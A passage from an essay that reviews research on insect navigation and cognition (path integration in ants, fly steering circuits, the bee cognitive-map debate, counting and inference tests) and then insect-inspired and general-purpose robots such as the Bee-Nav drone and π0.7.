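A few of the bees in Bhambore's experiment ignored the ball, hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from there. The researchers had designed the arena to make the ball necessary and couldn't count these attempts as successes. The bees still wanted only the sugar, but they tried to get it in a way the researchers had not intended. An engineer who builds a robot with equally limited goals should expect it to pursue them in unintended ways too.

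However, these experiments are weak evidence that insects could never acquire broader goals, because researchers use sugar as the reward knowing that bees will work for it. Bridges and colleagues found that their bees quickly lost interest in the boxes when the rewards became too small. A bee with some other goal would have had little chance to show it in an arena that contained only a ball and a flower.

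Ball rolling is the closest thing to an exception. If bumblebees roll balls for fun, they have at least one pursuit that doesn't bring in food. It is a small one, and there is no evidence that it leads to larger ones.

In 2017, Loukola suggested that bumblebees and many other animals might be able to solve complex tasks but do so only when their surroundings demand it, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Ball-rolling bees reveal complex learning*. If this is right, a bee can have abilities it never uses, and having them doesn't make it look for more to do. That fits the view that flexible intelligence can serve limited wants. McWaters and colleagues did not look at what else the quicker bees went after, so their results can't test that view further.

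## Do simple circuits explain what insects do?

A bee that rolls a ball to a hidden flower has to remember where the flower is and steer towards it. Biologists understand this navigation better than almost anything else insects do, and in the fruit fly they have traced it to particular cells. Navigation is therefore the clearest example of how a small brain represents a limited goal. Other things bees seem able to do, such as counting, might have equally simple explanations.

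### Keeping track of the way home

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* search for food on North African salt pans that have almost no landmarks, sometimes more than 100 metres from the nest. They find their way back by path integration, keeping track of their position by adding up the directions and distances they have travelled. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ants get their direction from the light of the sky, the earth's magnetic field and the wind, and that they measure distance by how fast the ground flows past their eyes and by a kind of step counting.

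Suppose an ant walks 30 m east and then 40 m north. Its nest is now √(30² + 40²) = 50 m away in a straight line, about 8 degrees south of exact south-west. Biologists call an ant's running estimate of the direction and distance back to its starting point the home vector.

Stone, Webb and colleagues (2017), in *An Anatomically Constrained Model for Path Integration in the Bee Brain*, proposed how the central complex, the brain region that represents heading, could perform path integration. The recordings behind the model came from nocturnal rainforest bees watching a simulated flight (Edinburgh Neuroscience, *Bee brain neuronal network responsible for navigation*, 2017). The model represents heading along eight directions, 45 degrees apart (Lochner, Honerkamp and colleagues, *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation*, 2024). A second group of cells adds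 up the insect's speed over time, and the current heading determines how much is added to each cell's total.

In a simplified version, each memory cell has a compass direction and keeps count of how far home lies in that direction. After the ant's walk east, the west cell holds 30, and the south-west and north-west cells hold 21.2 each, which is 30 times the cosine of 45 degrees. The walk north adds 40 to the south cell and 28.3 to the south-west cell. The south-west cell then holds 49.5, the south cell 40 and the west cell 30, while the cells on the opposite side hold the same numbers with a minus sign. (A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so a real circuit would have to count up and down from some middle level.)

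These totals form a smooth wave when plotted around the compass. The wave's peak is in the direction of home, and its height is the distance, 50 m. Each new stretch of the walk adds another wave to the total, and the sum of such waves is always a wave of the same shape. So the memory cells only need to add and subtract, however winding the path is.

### Carrying an ant to the wrong place

Moving the ant by hand shows that its home vector stores a direction and distance, not the nest's location. Suppose a researcher picks up the ant at the end of its walk and carries it 20 m to one side. The ant hasn't walked those 20 m, so its home vector stays the same. It runs 50 m to the south-west and ends up 20 m to one side of the nest.

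Voegeli and colleagues describe a more extreme case. Researchers caught ants at a food site and put them down at the nest entrance, amid the smell of the nest and other ants rushing in and out. The ants hurried away from the nest in the direction that would have taken them home from the food. Path integration resets to zero only once the ant is inside the nest. This is at least as sphexish as the wasp's repeated inspection of her burrow, because the ant runs away from the place it is trying to reach.

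An ant that has followed its home vector to the end without reaching the nest starts to search. If its surroundings have visible features, it can also use view memory, its stored information about how places look. Lochner and colleagues describe two ways this could work. The scene looks more like a stored view as the insect nears the place where it stored that view, so the insect can move in whatever direction improves the match. Or it can learn to sort views by whether it is facing left or right of home, and turn accordingly. Either method could bring the ant back over the last 20 m without the ant needing to know where it is.

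The mushroom bodies probably store these views. In *A neuromorphic model of the insect visual system for natural image processing*, Hines, Nordström and Barron (2026) cite an estimate that the visual input to a honeybee's mushroom bodies is about 1 per cent of what reaches the retina. Any one scene activates very few cells there, which keeps memories of different scenes from interfering with each other. In *A decentralised neural model explaining optimal integration of navigational strategies in insects*, Sun, Yue and Mangan (2020) propose that the mushroom bodies and central complex work together to combine views with path integration. They also think insects use one mechanism to retrace a familiar route and another to return from unfamiliar ground.

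### How a goal becomes a turn

To use a home vector, an insect must be able to turn until it faces the right way. Two groups described in 2024 how the fruit fly does this. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tethered flies on top of an air-supported ball, inside a screen that showed a bright bar. The bar moved as the fly turned, so it worked like a distant sun. A fly in this setup will often pick an apparently arbitrary direction and keep to it for hundreds of body lengths.

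The researchers recorded from one set of cells that acts as a compass and another that seemed to hold the direction the fly was trying to keep. When they made the bar jump by 90 degrees, the peak of activity in the compass cells moved by about 90 degrees too. The peak in the goal cells stayed where it was, as a goal signal should when an animal is knocked off course, and the fly then turned back to its original heading.

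The researchers then used a laser to activate the goal cells at one of two places, about half the width of the brain structure apart. The flies took up a different heading for each place, and the two headings differed by 166 degrees on average, close to the roughly 180 degrees they expected. This is much better evidence than the recordings, because the flies changed course when the researchers changed the goal signal.

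Steering cells compare the fly's heading with its goal. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) explains the comparison by treating heading and goal as arrows. The cells that turn the fly right receive a copy of the heading arrow rotated 67.5 degrees clockwise, and the cells that turn it left receive a copy rotated 67.5 degrees counterclockwise. Each side adds the goal arrow to its copy, and the fly turns toward the side with the longer result.

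For example, suppose a fly's goal is north but it faces 30 degrees left of north, and every arrow has a length of 1. The right-turning cells' copy points 37.5 degrees right of north, and adding the goal arrow gives a length of 1.89. The left-turning cells' copy points 97.5 degrees left of north, so the sum has a length of only 1.32. The right side is more active, so the fly turns right. Once it faces north, both copies are 67.5 degrees from the goal, both sums are 1.66, and the turning stops.

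The two sides also balance when the fly faces due south, which could leave it walking directly away from its goal. Engineers face the same problem with devices that keep an antenna or a gun pointed at a target. The fly seems to avoid this problem with another group of cells, whose copy of the heading is rotated by 180 degrees. These cells are most active when the fly faces away from its goal, and they make it turn faster without favouring either side. Westeinde and colleagues found that flies did turn quickly when facing away from their goal.

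Mussells Pires and colleagues also tested the steering cells directly. Activating them on one side of the brain usually made the fly turn to that side, though in 8 per cent of trials it did not. When the researchers blocked the output of some of these cells, flies were worse at keeping to directions they had learned.

A circuit like this can be very small. Mitchell and Webb (2026), in *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits*, derive rules for building one and give a minimal example with three compass neurons, three goal neurons and six steering neurons. It needs at least three compass neurons because firing rates can't be negative, and two directions added in positive amounts can't cover a full circle. They also simulated an irregular circuit, with unevenly spaced compass directions and unequal numbers of left and right steering cells, and it could still steer. The wiring therefore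 would not have to be exactly right for the circuit to evolve in an insect or for an engineer to copy it in a robot.

### Where the direction comes from

*A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (Siliciano, Minni and colleagues, 2026) describes flies that had a smell to return to, unlike the fly on the ball, which chose its direction for no obvious reason. The flies walked in the dark through a virtual corridor that smelled of cider vinegar, with a steady wind as their only external cue to direction. They followed one edge of the corridor, staying inside for about five seconds at a time. Then they wandered out into clean air, sometimes for hundreds of millimetres, and came back by a fairly direct path.

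The clean air contained no cue to where the corridor was, so the flies must have remembered the way. When the researchers removed the corridor while a fly was outside it, the fly kept walking in the direction that had previously taken it back to the odour. The goal cells began to signal the corridor's direction several seconds before the fly turned towards it, and flies found the corridor less reliably when the researchers silenced these cells.

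The flies don't seem to have stored how far away the edge was. After the corridor vanished, they didn't search around the place where they had last met it, although flies do search this way after losing a drop of sugar. Knowing the direction is enough to follow a plume, which may drift anyway.

Carlsmith's distinction between clean and messy agents only partly fits here. The fly's steering circuit is clean, because the goal direction is stored in one place and the rest of the circuit steers the fly toward whatever direction is there, even one set by a laser. But the goal cells hold only a direction. Their signal could not represent a desire for more vinegar than the fly can drink, although a laser can change it to send the fly east instead of west.

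### Do bees have a map?

An insect can get home by path integration alone. Bees also seem able to travel between places by routes they have never taken, and biologists have argued for decades over whether this requires a cognitive map, a single representation of how the places around the animal relate to each other. Two sceptics, quoted by Lochner and colleagues, say that an insect without such a map "knows where to go rather than where it is".

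The best evidence for a map comes from catching honeybees and releasing them somewhere else. *No Need for a Cognitive Map* (2011) describes an experiment in which Randolf Menzel and colleagues caught bees that were about to fly home from a feeder east of the hive, released them north of the feeder, and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew west, as if they were still at the feeder. When that didn't bring them home, they searched in widening loops. At some point in the search, most of them flew straight to the hive. Others flew to the feeder first and went home from there.

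The straight flights covered several hundred metres, and *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* (2019) adds that the bees could not see the hive or the feeder when they set off. Menzel's group argues that the bees had recognised where they were and worked out the way home. In *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, Menzel (2023) suggests that a bee remembers views of the landscape from the air together with compass directions, and that these memories form a network of places.

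Bees can also learn of a place from another bee's waggle dance, which signals the direction and distance of food. *Navigation outside of the box* (2014), a review that favours the map, reports that bees took shortcuts between a feeder they knew and a place they had learned of only from a dance. How often they did so depended on the distance and angle between the two. On this account, bees can combine what they learn from their own flights with what they learn from dances.

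Opponents think separate memories can explain the same flights. *No Need for a Cognitive Map* offers a model of this kind. In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) describe a version they call a vector map, in which a bee stores a home vector for each of several familiar places. If the bee comes across one of these places while searching, it recalls that place's vector and flies home. If it instead recalled a vector to the feeder, it would fly there first. To travel between two familiar places, it would add or subtract their vectors.

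Patel and colleagues tested whether bumblebees have the memories that a vector map requires. The bees walked from the hive to a feeder in a featureless arena, with only a pattern of polarised light overhead as a compass. After three days, the researchers rotated the pattern by 90 degrees and carried some bees directly to the feeder, so those bees had no outward walk from which to calculate the way home. The bees still walked in straight lines, mostly in the direction that would have been right during training. With more experience under the rotated light, bees formed a new long-term memory of the way home and kept the old one. The experiments did not test whether bees can combine two memories into a new route, so they show that bees have the parts of a vector map but not that bees use them as one.

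Voegeli and colleagues tested this in ants. They trained each ant to visit two feeders at the ends of separate channels, with walls that hid the landscape but left a strip of sky visible. One feeder was 4.5 m from the nest. The other was 5.7 m away, at an angle of 45 degrees to the first. Subtracting the first feeder's vector from the second's gives the direct route from the first to the second, which runs about 4 m to the side and half a metre back towards the nest. The researchers then removed the food from the first feeder and opened a new channel that led off to both sides.

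Of 60 ants, 40 made their first U-turn on the side where the second feeder should have been. Ants that knew only one feeder went equally often to either side. Seeing only a strip of sky also distorts an ant's compass, by an amount that depends on the time of day. The ants searched closer to where their distorted compass would have put the feeder than to its true position, an error that a smell or an overlooked landmark seems unlikely to produce. The ants had only two ways to go and a third of them chose the wrong one, so this is evidence for a real but modest ability.

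Taking a new shortcut does not prove that an insect has a cognitive map, although biologists used to treat it as proof. In *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019) found that small additions to the path integration circuit would let an insect store food vectors and take shortcuts between feeders. The older evidence for shortcuts also has problems. According to *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), a famous report of honeybee shortcuts held up only when the bees could see prominent landmarks at one site from the other. That review is mainly about rats, for which psychologists invented the idea of a cognitive map. Of the available studies that used the classic rat maze, counting the original, only about 17 per cent found a clear preference for the shortcut.

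The two sides now disagree less than they appear to. Menzel's network of pictures and Patel's set of places with vectors both consist of remembered places and directions between them. Lochner and colleagues treat maps as a matter of degree, ranging from a detailed grid to a mere sense of which way to go. The two sides still disagree about whether a bee can consult its memories of places other than where it is or where it is going. Teaching walking bees that a wall separates two feeders might be a way to test this. Bees using vector subtraction would head straight at the wall, while bees with a good enough map should set off towards the gap.

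For now, the vector account explains more than the map account with fewer assumptions, and researchers have shown that insects have the memories the vector account requires. The radar flights don't rule out either account.

### Same, different, above and below

Bees also seem to learn abstract relations. In a matching task, a bee sees a sample pattern, flies on, and gets sugar only if it then chooses the same pattern. *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions* cites evidence that a honeybee can remember the sample for about five seconds. Bees that do well at the task seem to have some concept of sameness.

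Bees may not need a concept of sameness to solve the matching task. *Bumblebees Learn a Relational Rule but Switch to a Win-Stay/Lose-Switch Heuristic* (MaBouDi, Solvi and Chittka, 2020) describes a network, built by Alex Cope and colleagues in 2018, that behaves like bees in this task even though nothing in it represents sameness or difference. This could work if neurons respond more weakly to a pattern they have just responded to. A weak response would then go with "same" and a strong one with "different", whatever the pattern, and the network would only have to learn whether weak or strong responses bring sugar.

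There is a similar doubt about whether bees learn spatial relations, such as one shape being above another. Guiraud and colleagues reported in 2018 that bees could solve such a task by scanning the parts of the display one after another. For instance, a bee that always scans from the bottom up could learn which shape should come first and ignore how the shapes are arranged. MaBouDi and colleagues add that some bees may still follow the abstract rule.

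If the bee solves the task by scanning, it has not learned the relation and should fail when made to scan from the top. A network that responds to repetition would keep working with new patterns, sounds or smells, as long as they tired its neurons in the same way. It would do most of what we expect from a concept of sameness, but it would not let the animal think about sameness when there was no pattern to compare.

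### Larger and smaller

MaBouDi and colleagues' own experiment shows that an average can easily hide what bees are doing. They trained 18 bumblebees on displays of six discs, three with a larger shape and three with a smaller one. Some bees found sugar water at the larger shapes and bitter quinine at the smaller ones, and the others found the reverse. A medium shape was the larger one on some visits and the smaller one on others, so a bee couldn't succeed by learning that a particular size was good.

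Over 30 visits, the bees' overall accuracy rose steadily to 70 per cent, as if they were slowly getting better at the rule, but their first choices became less accurate in the last ten visits. Only 54 per cent of those were right, which is no better than guessing, compared with 72 per cent in visits 11 to 20. Their second choices, meanwhile, had improved to 73 per cent.

The bees had apparently switched to trying any disc, then staying with that size if it was sweet and changing to the other size if it was bitter. With this method, a bee doesn't have to compare sizes before it lands, but it gets a bad taste about half the time. In unrewarded tests after training, the bees still chose by relative size, so they had not forgotten the rule.

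In this case, the simpler explanation is true only of the later visits. The case also shows that a bee may have an ability and not bother to use it, as Loukola suggested after the ball-rolling experiments. Anyone who tested only well-trained bees and looked only at their first choices during training would have concluded that bumblebees can't learn the rule.

### Counting

Honeybees can learn to choose displays by the number of dots, and they tend to associate smaller numbers with the left and larger ones with the right. But displays with more dots usually also have other features, such as a larger total area or more total edge. A bee that chose the display with more edge would often pick the correct one without judging number. Experimenters can vary the sizes of the dots to prevent this, but it is hard to remove every such clue at once.

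In 2019, Vera Vasas and Lars Chittka showed that a model with only four neurons could estimate number, provided that the insect inspected the items one after another. A bee that flies past three dots sees three changes, so the circuit only needs to register each change and keep a running total. MaBouDi and colleagues cite this work as one reason to think that bees may use something other than number itself.

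It is debatable whether the four-neuron circuit is an alternative to counting, since a child who touches apples one at a time and adds one for each is also inspecting items in sequence and keeping a total. The child can do much more with the result, such as say it aloud or compare it with the number of plates. But the edge-length and four-neuron explanations predict different mistakes. A bee that relies on edge length should go wrong when a few large dots have more edge than many small ones, while a bee with the four-neuron circuit should go wrong when it passes the same dot twice.

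### Working out which one is left

*Inferential reasoning abilities in wild-caught bumblebees* (Martin-Ordas, 2024) tested whether bees can reason by exclusion. If food is in one of two places and the first is empty, an animal that reasons this way should expect food in the second. Bees in a clear tube touched paper strips wet with either sugar water or plain water. Each of the three experiments used 30 bees.

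In the simplest experiment, a bee touched a strip with no sugar and then chose between that strip's position and another. Most bees chose the other position. They might have expected sugar there, or they might only have been avoiding the place where they had just found none. The second experiment therefore used three strips, and the sugar was always on one of two neighbouring strips. When the middle strip had no sugar, a bee that was merely avoiding it should have picked the two outside strips equally often. Bees chose the outside strip that could have had sugar 64 per cent of the time and the other outside strip 23 per cent.

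Martin-Ordas's bees didn't need to make an inference either. In earlier trials, they had found sugar on both strips of the pair but never on the third strip. A bee would make the same choices if it avoided the strip it had just tried and otherwise went where it had found sugar before.

The third experiment avoids this problem by using two pairs of strips, with sugar on one strip in each pair. After finding no sugar on one strip, bees chose its partner in about 65 per cent of trials. Martin-Ordas concludes that the bees may have represented an "or" between the two strips of a pair. But the partner was only 4 mm away and the other pair was 15 mm away, so a bee that avoided the first strip and stayed nearby would also have chosen the partner. Martin-Ordas rejects the idea that the first strip drew the bee's attention to its pair because of the result with three strips, but that result has the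 other explanation just given.

A single inference would explain all three experiments, whereas explaining them by simple habits requires two different ones, which counts slightly in favour of reasoning. A stronger test would place the partner farther away than the strips of the other pair, so that a bee that stayed nearby would choose wrongly.

### Control, habit and value

*Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions* aims to move beyond this back-and-forth between clever and simple explanations. Executive functions are the processes that control behaviour when an automatic response won't do. The main ones are inhibiting a response, shifting between rules and updating what is in memory. For example, crickets on a painfully hot floor first stay close to the walls, as frightened crickets do. They have to leave the wall to find the one cool spot, and with practice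 they do.

The review concludes that psychologists can usefully apply these ideas to insects, but it does not conclude that insects have been shown to have executive functions like ours. It suggests looking for signs that a fixed rule would not be expected to produce. An animal that controls its behaviour should trade speed against accuracy, do worse when two responses conflict, and change as its brain develops or ages. The review warns that behaviour that looks flexible may come from specialised routines, and that "executive function" could become a label for any clever behaviour. This seems right, but doing worse under conflict is weak evidence on its own, because two simple habits can also interfere with each other.

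The review doesn't discuss outcome devaluation, the test in which researchers make a reward worthless and see whether the animal stops working for it. Some of its examples are similar to this test. In one, honeybees that received a painful stimulus together with an attractive odour later responded to the odour by extending their stings. The odour's value had changed for the bees, but they learned this by experiencing the odour itself. A devaluation test measures whether an animal will change an action because of what it has learned elsewhere about the action's result.

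Siliciano and colleagues ran something closer to the companion test, in which the reward comes whether or not the animal acts. After a fly had tracked the vinegar corridor, they replayed the same sequence of odour pulses regardless of where the fly walked. At first, the fly kept heading in the direction that used to lead to the odour. After more pulses, it gave this up and drifted upwind, as an untrained fly would.

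In a rat, this behaviour would look goal-directed, but the fly may simply store the direction it is facing whenever it meets the odour. During the playback, the pulses arrived while the fly was facing many different directions, which would soon have overwritten the old one. Siliciano and colleagues' model works this way and gives the same result, without representing that walking one way causes the odour. To test whether the fly's return depends on still wanting the odour, researchers could pair vinegar with something unpleasant after the fly has learned the corridor's direction, then remove the odour and see whether the fly still tries to go back. If it did, its goal cells would be guiding it towards something it no longer wanted.

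### How much a simple explanation takes away

Some simple explanations show that an insect lacks an ability it seemed to have. If bees choose displays by the length of the edges, they aren't counting, and they will fail when edge length no longer corresponds to the number of items. By contrast, an ant that uses path integration, adding up its movements in a ring of cells, has worked out the way home. Explaining how the cells do this doesn't show that the ant lacks the ability, just as explaining transistors doesn't show that a calculator can't add.

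It also matters whether anyone has found the circuit in the animal. The models of counting and matching show that a small network would be enough for these tasks, but we don't yet know whether bees do them that way. The evidence for the steering circuit is stronger because researchers have recorded from its cells, activated them and silenced them.

It is also easy to exaggerate how little circuitry these behaviors need. Twelve neurons can steer only if something else supplies a compass and a goal, and four neurons can count only if the eyes have already picked out the things to be counted. Much of an insect's brain does that earlier work, so an engineer who copies only the last step will have to provide the rest.

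Simple circuits also tend to rely on things that have always been true. An ant normally gets to its nest by walking there, so its home vector is a good guide to whether it has arrived. When an experimenter moved an ant by hand, this was no longer true, and the ant ran away from its nest entrance. This supports Yudkowsky's point that insects are competent where evolution prepared them, although the ants that took a shortcut between feeders show that a mechanism can be useful somewhat beyond the task it evolved for.

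Of the three views, the one that many limited mechanisms are enough fits insect navigation best. The insect combines a vector, a few remembered views and a steering circuit, and nothing in the accounts above requires it to search through possible plans. It is less certain that the goals would stay limited. A direction is a small goal because of what the cells can represent, but the same steering circuit would work just as well in a robot that chose one direction after another to serve a larger aim.

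## What insect-like designs achieve in robots

De Croon and colleagues reviewed insect-inspired robots in 2022. Since then, de Croon's group at Delft University of Technology has come much closer to reliable long-distance navigation with a small drone that learns the surroundings of its home much as a honeybee does. The drone uses very little memory, but it does almost nothing except find its way home. Other engineers have trained large general networks that let robots fold laundry, make beds and follow written instructions, but these networks need far more data and computing.

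### How Bee-Nav finds home

Before they start to forage, honeybees make one or more short learning flights near the hive. They can then fly a long way out on a winding path and come back almost straight. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026) describes Bee-Nav, a system that copies this sequence. Its drone has a camera with a view in all directions, a sensor that measures how fast the ground slides past, a laser that measures height, and a gyroscope that registers turns. The last three are enough for path integration, which gives the drone a constant estimate of the way home.

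In a new place, the drone first flies loops within a few metres of home and takes pictures. Its software labels each picture with the home vector that path integration gives at that moment. For example, if the drone faces north and estimates that it is 3 m east and 4 m north of home, the label says that home is 3 m to its left and 4 m behind it. A small neural network trains on the labelled pictures until it can produce a home vector from a picture alone. Engineers call this self-supervised learning because the robot supplies its own labels, without GPS or a human teacher.

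A few dozen pictures are enough, partly because each one shows the whole horizon. Shifting a picture sideways imitates what the drone would see facing another way, so the software can turn one picture into 360 training examples, one for each degree. Ou and colleagues first flew the drone in a plain spiral, but the network learned misleading cues, so they switched to the back-and-forth loops of a wasp.

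After training, the drone flies off, tracking its position by path integration. To return, it flies straight to where path integration places home. Because that estimate drifts, the drone usually arrives some distance from the right spot, and it then steers with the network. It takes a picture, turns in the direction the network gives, moves forward and repeats. In calm conditions, each step is 10 cm plus 13 per cent of the estimated distance to home, so the drone moves 1.4 m when home seems to be 10 m away and 23 cm when it seems to be 1 m away.

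Obstacle avoidance is a separate mechanism that resembles Brooks's designs. When something is too close in front, a simple rule interrupts navigation, turns the drone towards whichever side is clear and moves it forward. If both sides are also blocked, the drone makes a larger turn and tries again. No part of the system plans a route around the obstacle.

### How far a small learned area reaches

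The drone only has to learn the area where path integration might leave it. To estimate the size of this area, Ou and colleagues simulated 1,000 flights in which a drone flew a search pattern for three minutes and then headed home. With sensor errors like those of the real drone, 99 per cent of the flights ended inside a circle covering 3.84 per cent of the total flight area.

The area of a circle grows with the square of its radius, so if the drone has to learn 3.84 per cent of its flight area, the learned radius has to be √0.0384, or 0.196, of the flight radius. A drone that learns a radius of 10 m can therefore fly about 10 ÷ 0.196 = 51 m from home. With better path integration, from an insect-inspired method that uses a compass, the learned share falls to 0.24 per cent. The drone can then fly up to about 10 ÷ √0.0024 = 204 m from home after learning the same 10 m radius. Ou and colleagues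 roughly estimated the learned share at 3.4 per cent for honeybees and 7.6 per cent for desert ants.

These distances are only a rule of thumb, because the share depends on the length of the flight. Without a compass, heading errors build up over time, so a longer flight needs a larger share. The real drone flew without a compass and learned a radius of 10 m, yet in one outdoor test it came back from about 150 m away, further than the rule suggests. One likely reason is that the network can work beyond the area it has learned. In some simulated forests, it guided the drone home from 2.5 times the learned radius. The rule is also based on a 99 per cent success rate, which the real drone did not reach on its longest flights.

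### Why a rough direction is enough

The network's directions are often well off, since it learned from labels that were themselves inexact. Homing still generally works as long as the error stays below 90 degrees. If the drone is a distance d from home and takes a step of length s at an angle θ to the true direction, then:

new distance² = d² + s² − 2ds × cos θ

If the drone is 10 m from home and takes a 1.4 m step, it ends up 8.97 m from home with a heading error of 40 degrees, 9.38 m with an error of 60 degrees, and 10.1 m with an error of 90 degrees. A step of this size brings the drone closer to home if the error is below about 86 degrees, and that limit approaches 90 degrees as the steps get shorter.

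The drone takes a new picture after every step, so one bad direction does little harm if the next is better. In the simulation, errors in direction mostly stayed below about 40 degrees within the learned area. The resulting path winds. Ou and colleagues found similar winding in records of honeybee flights, which fits the idea that bees also train their view memory by path integration. They consider this evidence preliminary because other causes could make a bee's path wind.

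### What the flights showed

In a 10 m square indoor arena, the drone came within half a metre of home in all 48 homing tests. It then made complete trips of 30 to 110 m at several indoor and outdoor sites, and succeeded every time. For these trips it used a 3.4-kilobyte network with 868 parameters.

The longest trips, of 200 to 600 m, were over a 400 by 500 m open field. The smallest network was not accurate enough there, so Ou and colleagues used one of 42 kilobytes. The drone got home on 70 per cent of these flights. Only three failed, which means there were about ten attempts, and the success rate could easily change with more. On trips of 200 to 330 m, the drone got home 80 per cent of the time in light wind and 50 per cent in strong wind. MAVLab's *Honeybees teach drones how to navigate*, the Delft group's own account, explains that wind forced the drone to tilt, which made its pictures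 harder to use. Sun glare also caused problems.

Even Bee-Nav's larger network is thousands of times smaller than a typical metric map. The map-based flying robot with the lowest memory use that Ou and colleagues cite needs 500 kilobytes to navigate an area of 4 by 5 m. But Bee-Nav can guide a drone back to only one place, and Ou and colleagues say they gave up the advantages of a map to reduce computation.

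Bee-Nav's independence also has limits. The researchers trained most of the networks on a laptop after the learning flight, although training on the drone's own small computer worked in the indoor arena, even when it began during the flight and ended a minute after landing. The large field had little to see near home, so they laid a pole and two other large objects on the ground as landmarks. Some simulated flights that started outside the learned area got stuck near trees that blocked the view. A long corridor where every stretch looks the same would be a problem for a network of any size.

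The drone can't recognise home either. The researchers ended each flight when it was close enough and leave precise landing to future work. On the way out, the drone followed a preset path, and it did no job at the far end. A foraging bee also has to find flowers, work out how to get into them and decide when it has a full load, so Bee-Nav reproduces only one part of a foraging flight, the trip home.

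### From Sahabot 2 to the flyers of 2026

Engineers have needed more than a quarter of a century to reproduce even part of insect navigation in robots. Around 2000, a wheeled robot called Sahabot 2 used the strategies of desert ants in the desert, but its makers tested path integration and visual homing separately. In 2019, a six-legged robot called AntBot walked home outdoors by path integration. A year later, two researchers put a model of the insect central complex on a small flying robot, which drifted by about 1.5 m for every 100 m it flew. In 2025, a robot car called Antcar homed from up to 18 m away with a 9-kilobyte network modelled on the insect mushroom body, after people had driven it through its learning walks.

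In *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot* (November 2026), Misiek, Philippides and colleagues gave a four-wheeled robot two estimates of the direction of its nest, one from path integration and one from the views it had learned so far. The robot controls its own learning walks by comparing the two. When they disagree, it drives slowly in spirals, often stops to turn on the spot and returns early. As the views improve, the disagreement shrinks and the walks become longer and straighter.

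The researchers let the robot learn from scratch six times on a lawn at the University of Sussex and recorded 44 walks. Its greatest distance from the nest averaged 4.2 m on the first walk and 15.2 m from the fifth walk on. After each walk, they carried it to a spot 12 m from the nest and made it search by sight alone. Its searches became better centred on the nest with experience. The robot's exploring depends on one quantity, the disagreement between two estimates, and fades as that quantity falls, though an onlooker might call the robot curious. This is a good example of learning with a built-in end point, although a person still had to reset the robot's path integration before each new walk.

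Rajbhandari, Veda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding visual attention beehind bee-inspired UAV navigation*, trained a simulated drone to cross tunnels with obstacles, using only the apparent motion of its surroundings. It learned a purely reactive policy that kept it in the middle of the open space, as bees do. However, the simulator calculated this motion from the exact positions of the walls and pillars, whereas a real drone would have to estimate it from its camera.

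At the smallest scale, engineers at MIT have built a flapping-wing robot that carries its own sensors and computer in a 244-milligram package. According to *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers* (Zewe, 2026), it can follow a complex path and land on a sunflower without the laboratory's motion-tracking system. It still gets its power through a connection to an outside source, because robots of this kind cannot yet carry their own energy supply as a bee does in its crop.

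### Robots that take instructions

The main alternatives to these designs are general robot policies, which are large neural networks trained on broad data to control robots across many tasks. Most are vision-language-action models. Engineers start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work until it can turn a camera image and an instruction into movements.

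One of the most capable is π0.7, from the American company Physical Intelligence. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each test the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as to tidy things away or wipe up a spill. It succeeded much more often with π0.7 than with the company's earlier models. The same network made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes about as well as separate networks that each specialised in one job. It also folded T-shirts with a pair of large robot arms for which it had no laundry data, and got about as far as experienced human operators did on their first try with those arms.

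In another test, the robot was told to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, the reverse of what it had seen in training. Robots running earlier models often failed to follow such an instruction and sorted the items the usual way, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever. The robot running π0.7 mostly followed the instruction. This shows flexibility, but it also means the robot will throw away good dishes if told to.

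The robot sometimes needed more help with new tasks. A person coached it step by step through cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. The researchers then used this coaching to train the part of the system that chooses the steps, so that it could give the instructions itself. Trained bumblebees similarly helped other bees with the locked box, but bees can't learn from verbal instructions.

### Who plans and who moves

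Most of these systems separate choosing what to do next from controlling movement. In π0.7, one network breaks a task such as cleaning the kitchen into short steps such as "open the fridge door". A second network, a simple world model, generates an image of how the scene should look after the step. The main network then produces a short sequence of arm movements that should bring the scene closer to that image. The images were critical to success when the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, because it had only seen food moved the other way.

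In *Helix*, the robot maker Figure splits control between a slow network that handles goals and a fast reactive policy that sends commands to the joints 200 times a second. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version with a still lower layer, which the company trained entirely in simulation. These layers resemble those in Brooks's robots, except that Brooks's lowest layers could do something useful without the higher ones, while Figure's fast network carries out aims it receives from the slow one.

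Google DeepMind sells the parts as separate models. According to IT Brief UK, Gemini Robotics 2 consists of one model for action, one for reasoning and one that runs on the robot. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says that the reasoning model can detect a spill or a slip in video of a task in progress. The pump repair robot would need this kind of check at the empty bin. A newer version of the action model came out in November 2026, and InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) describes it as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and speed of learning.

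In another approach, a general language model looks at the scene, writes code that uses the robot's cameras and arms, runs the code, and rewrites it if the result is wrong. According to *HexaShell* (2026), one leaderboard for such agents distinguishes those that work alone from those that direct a separately trained robot model. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by late November 2026, language models held the top two places in an index of robot control, ahead of every network designed for robots. Across 21 language models, those that were better at ordinary programming were usually better at controlling robots too. This counts against the view that robots will gain skills one specialised module at a time.

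### Success in unfamiliar places

The clearest test in real homes took place in September 2026, when Figure sent humanoid robots into 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes they had never entered, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56 per cent of the trials, compared with 9 per cent for a version that had not first trained on a large collection of human behaviour. 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials.

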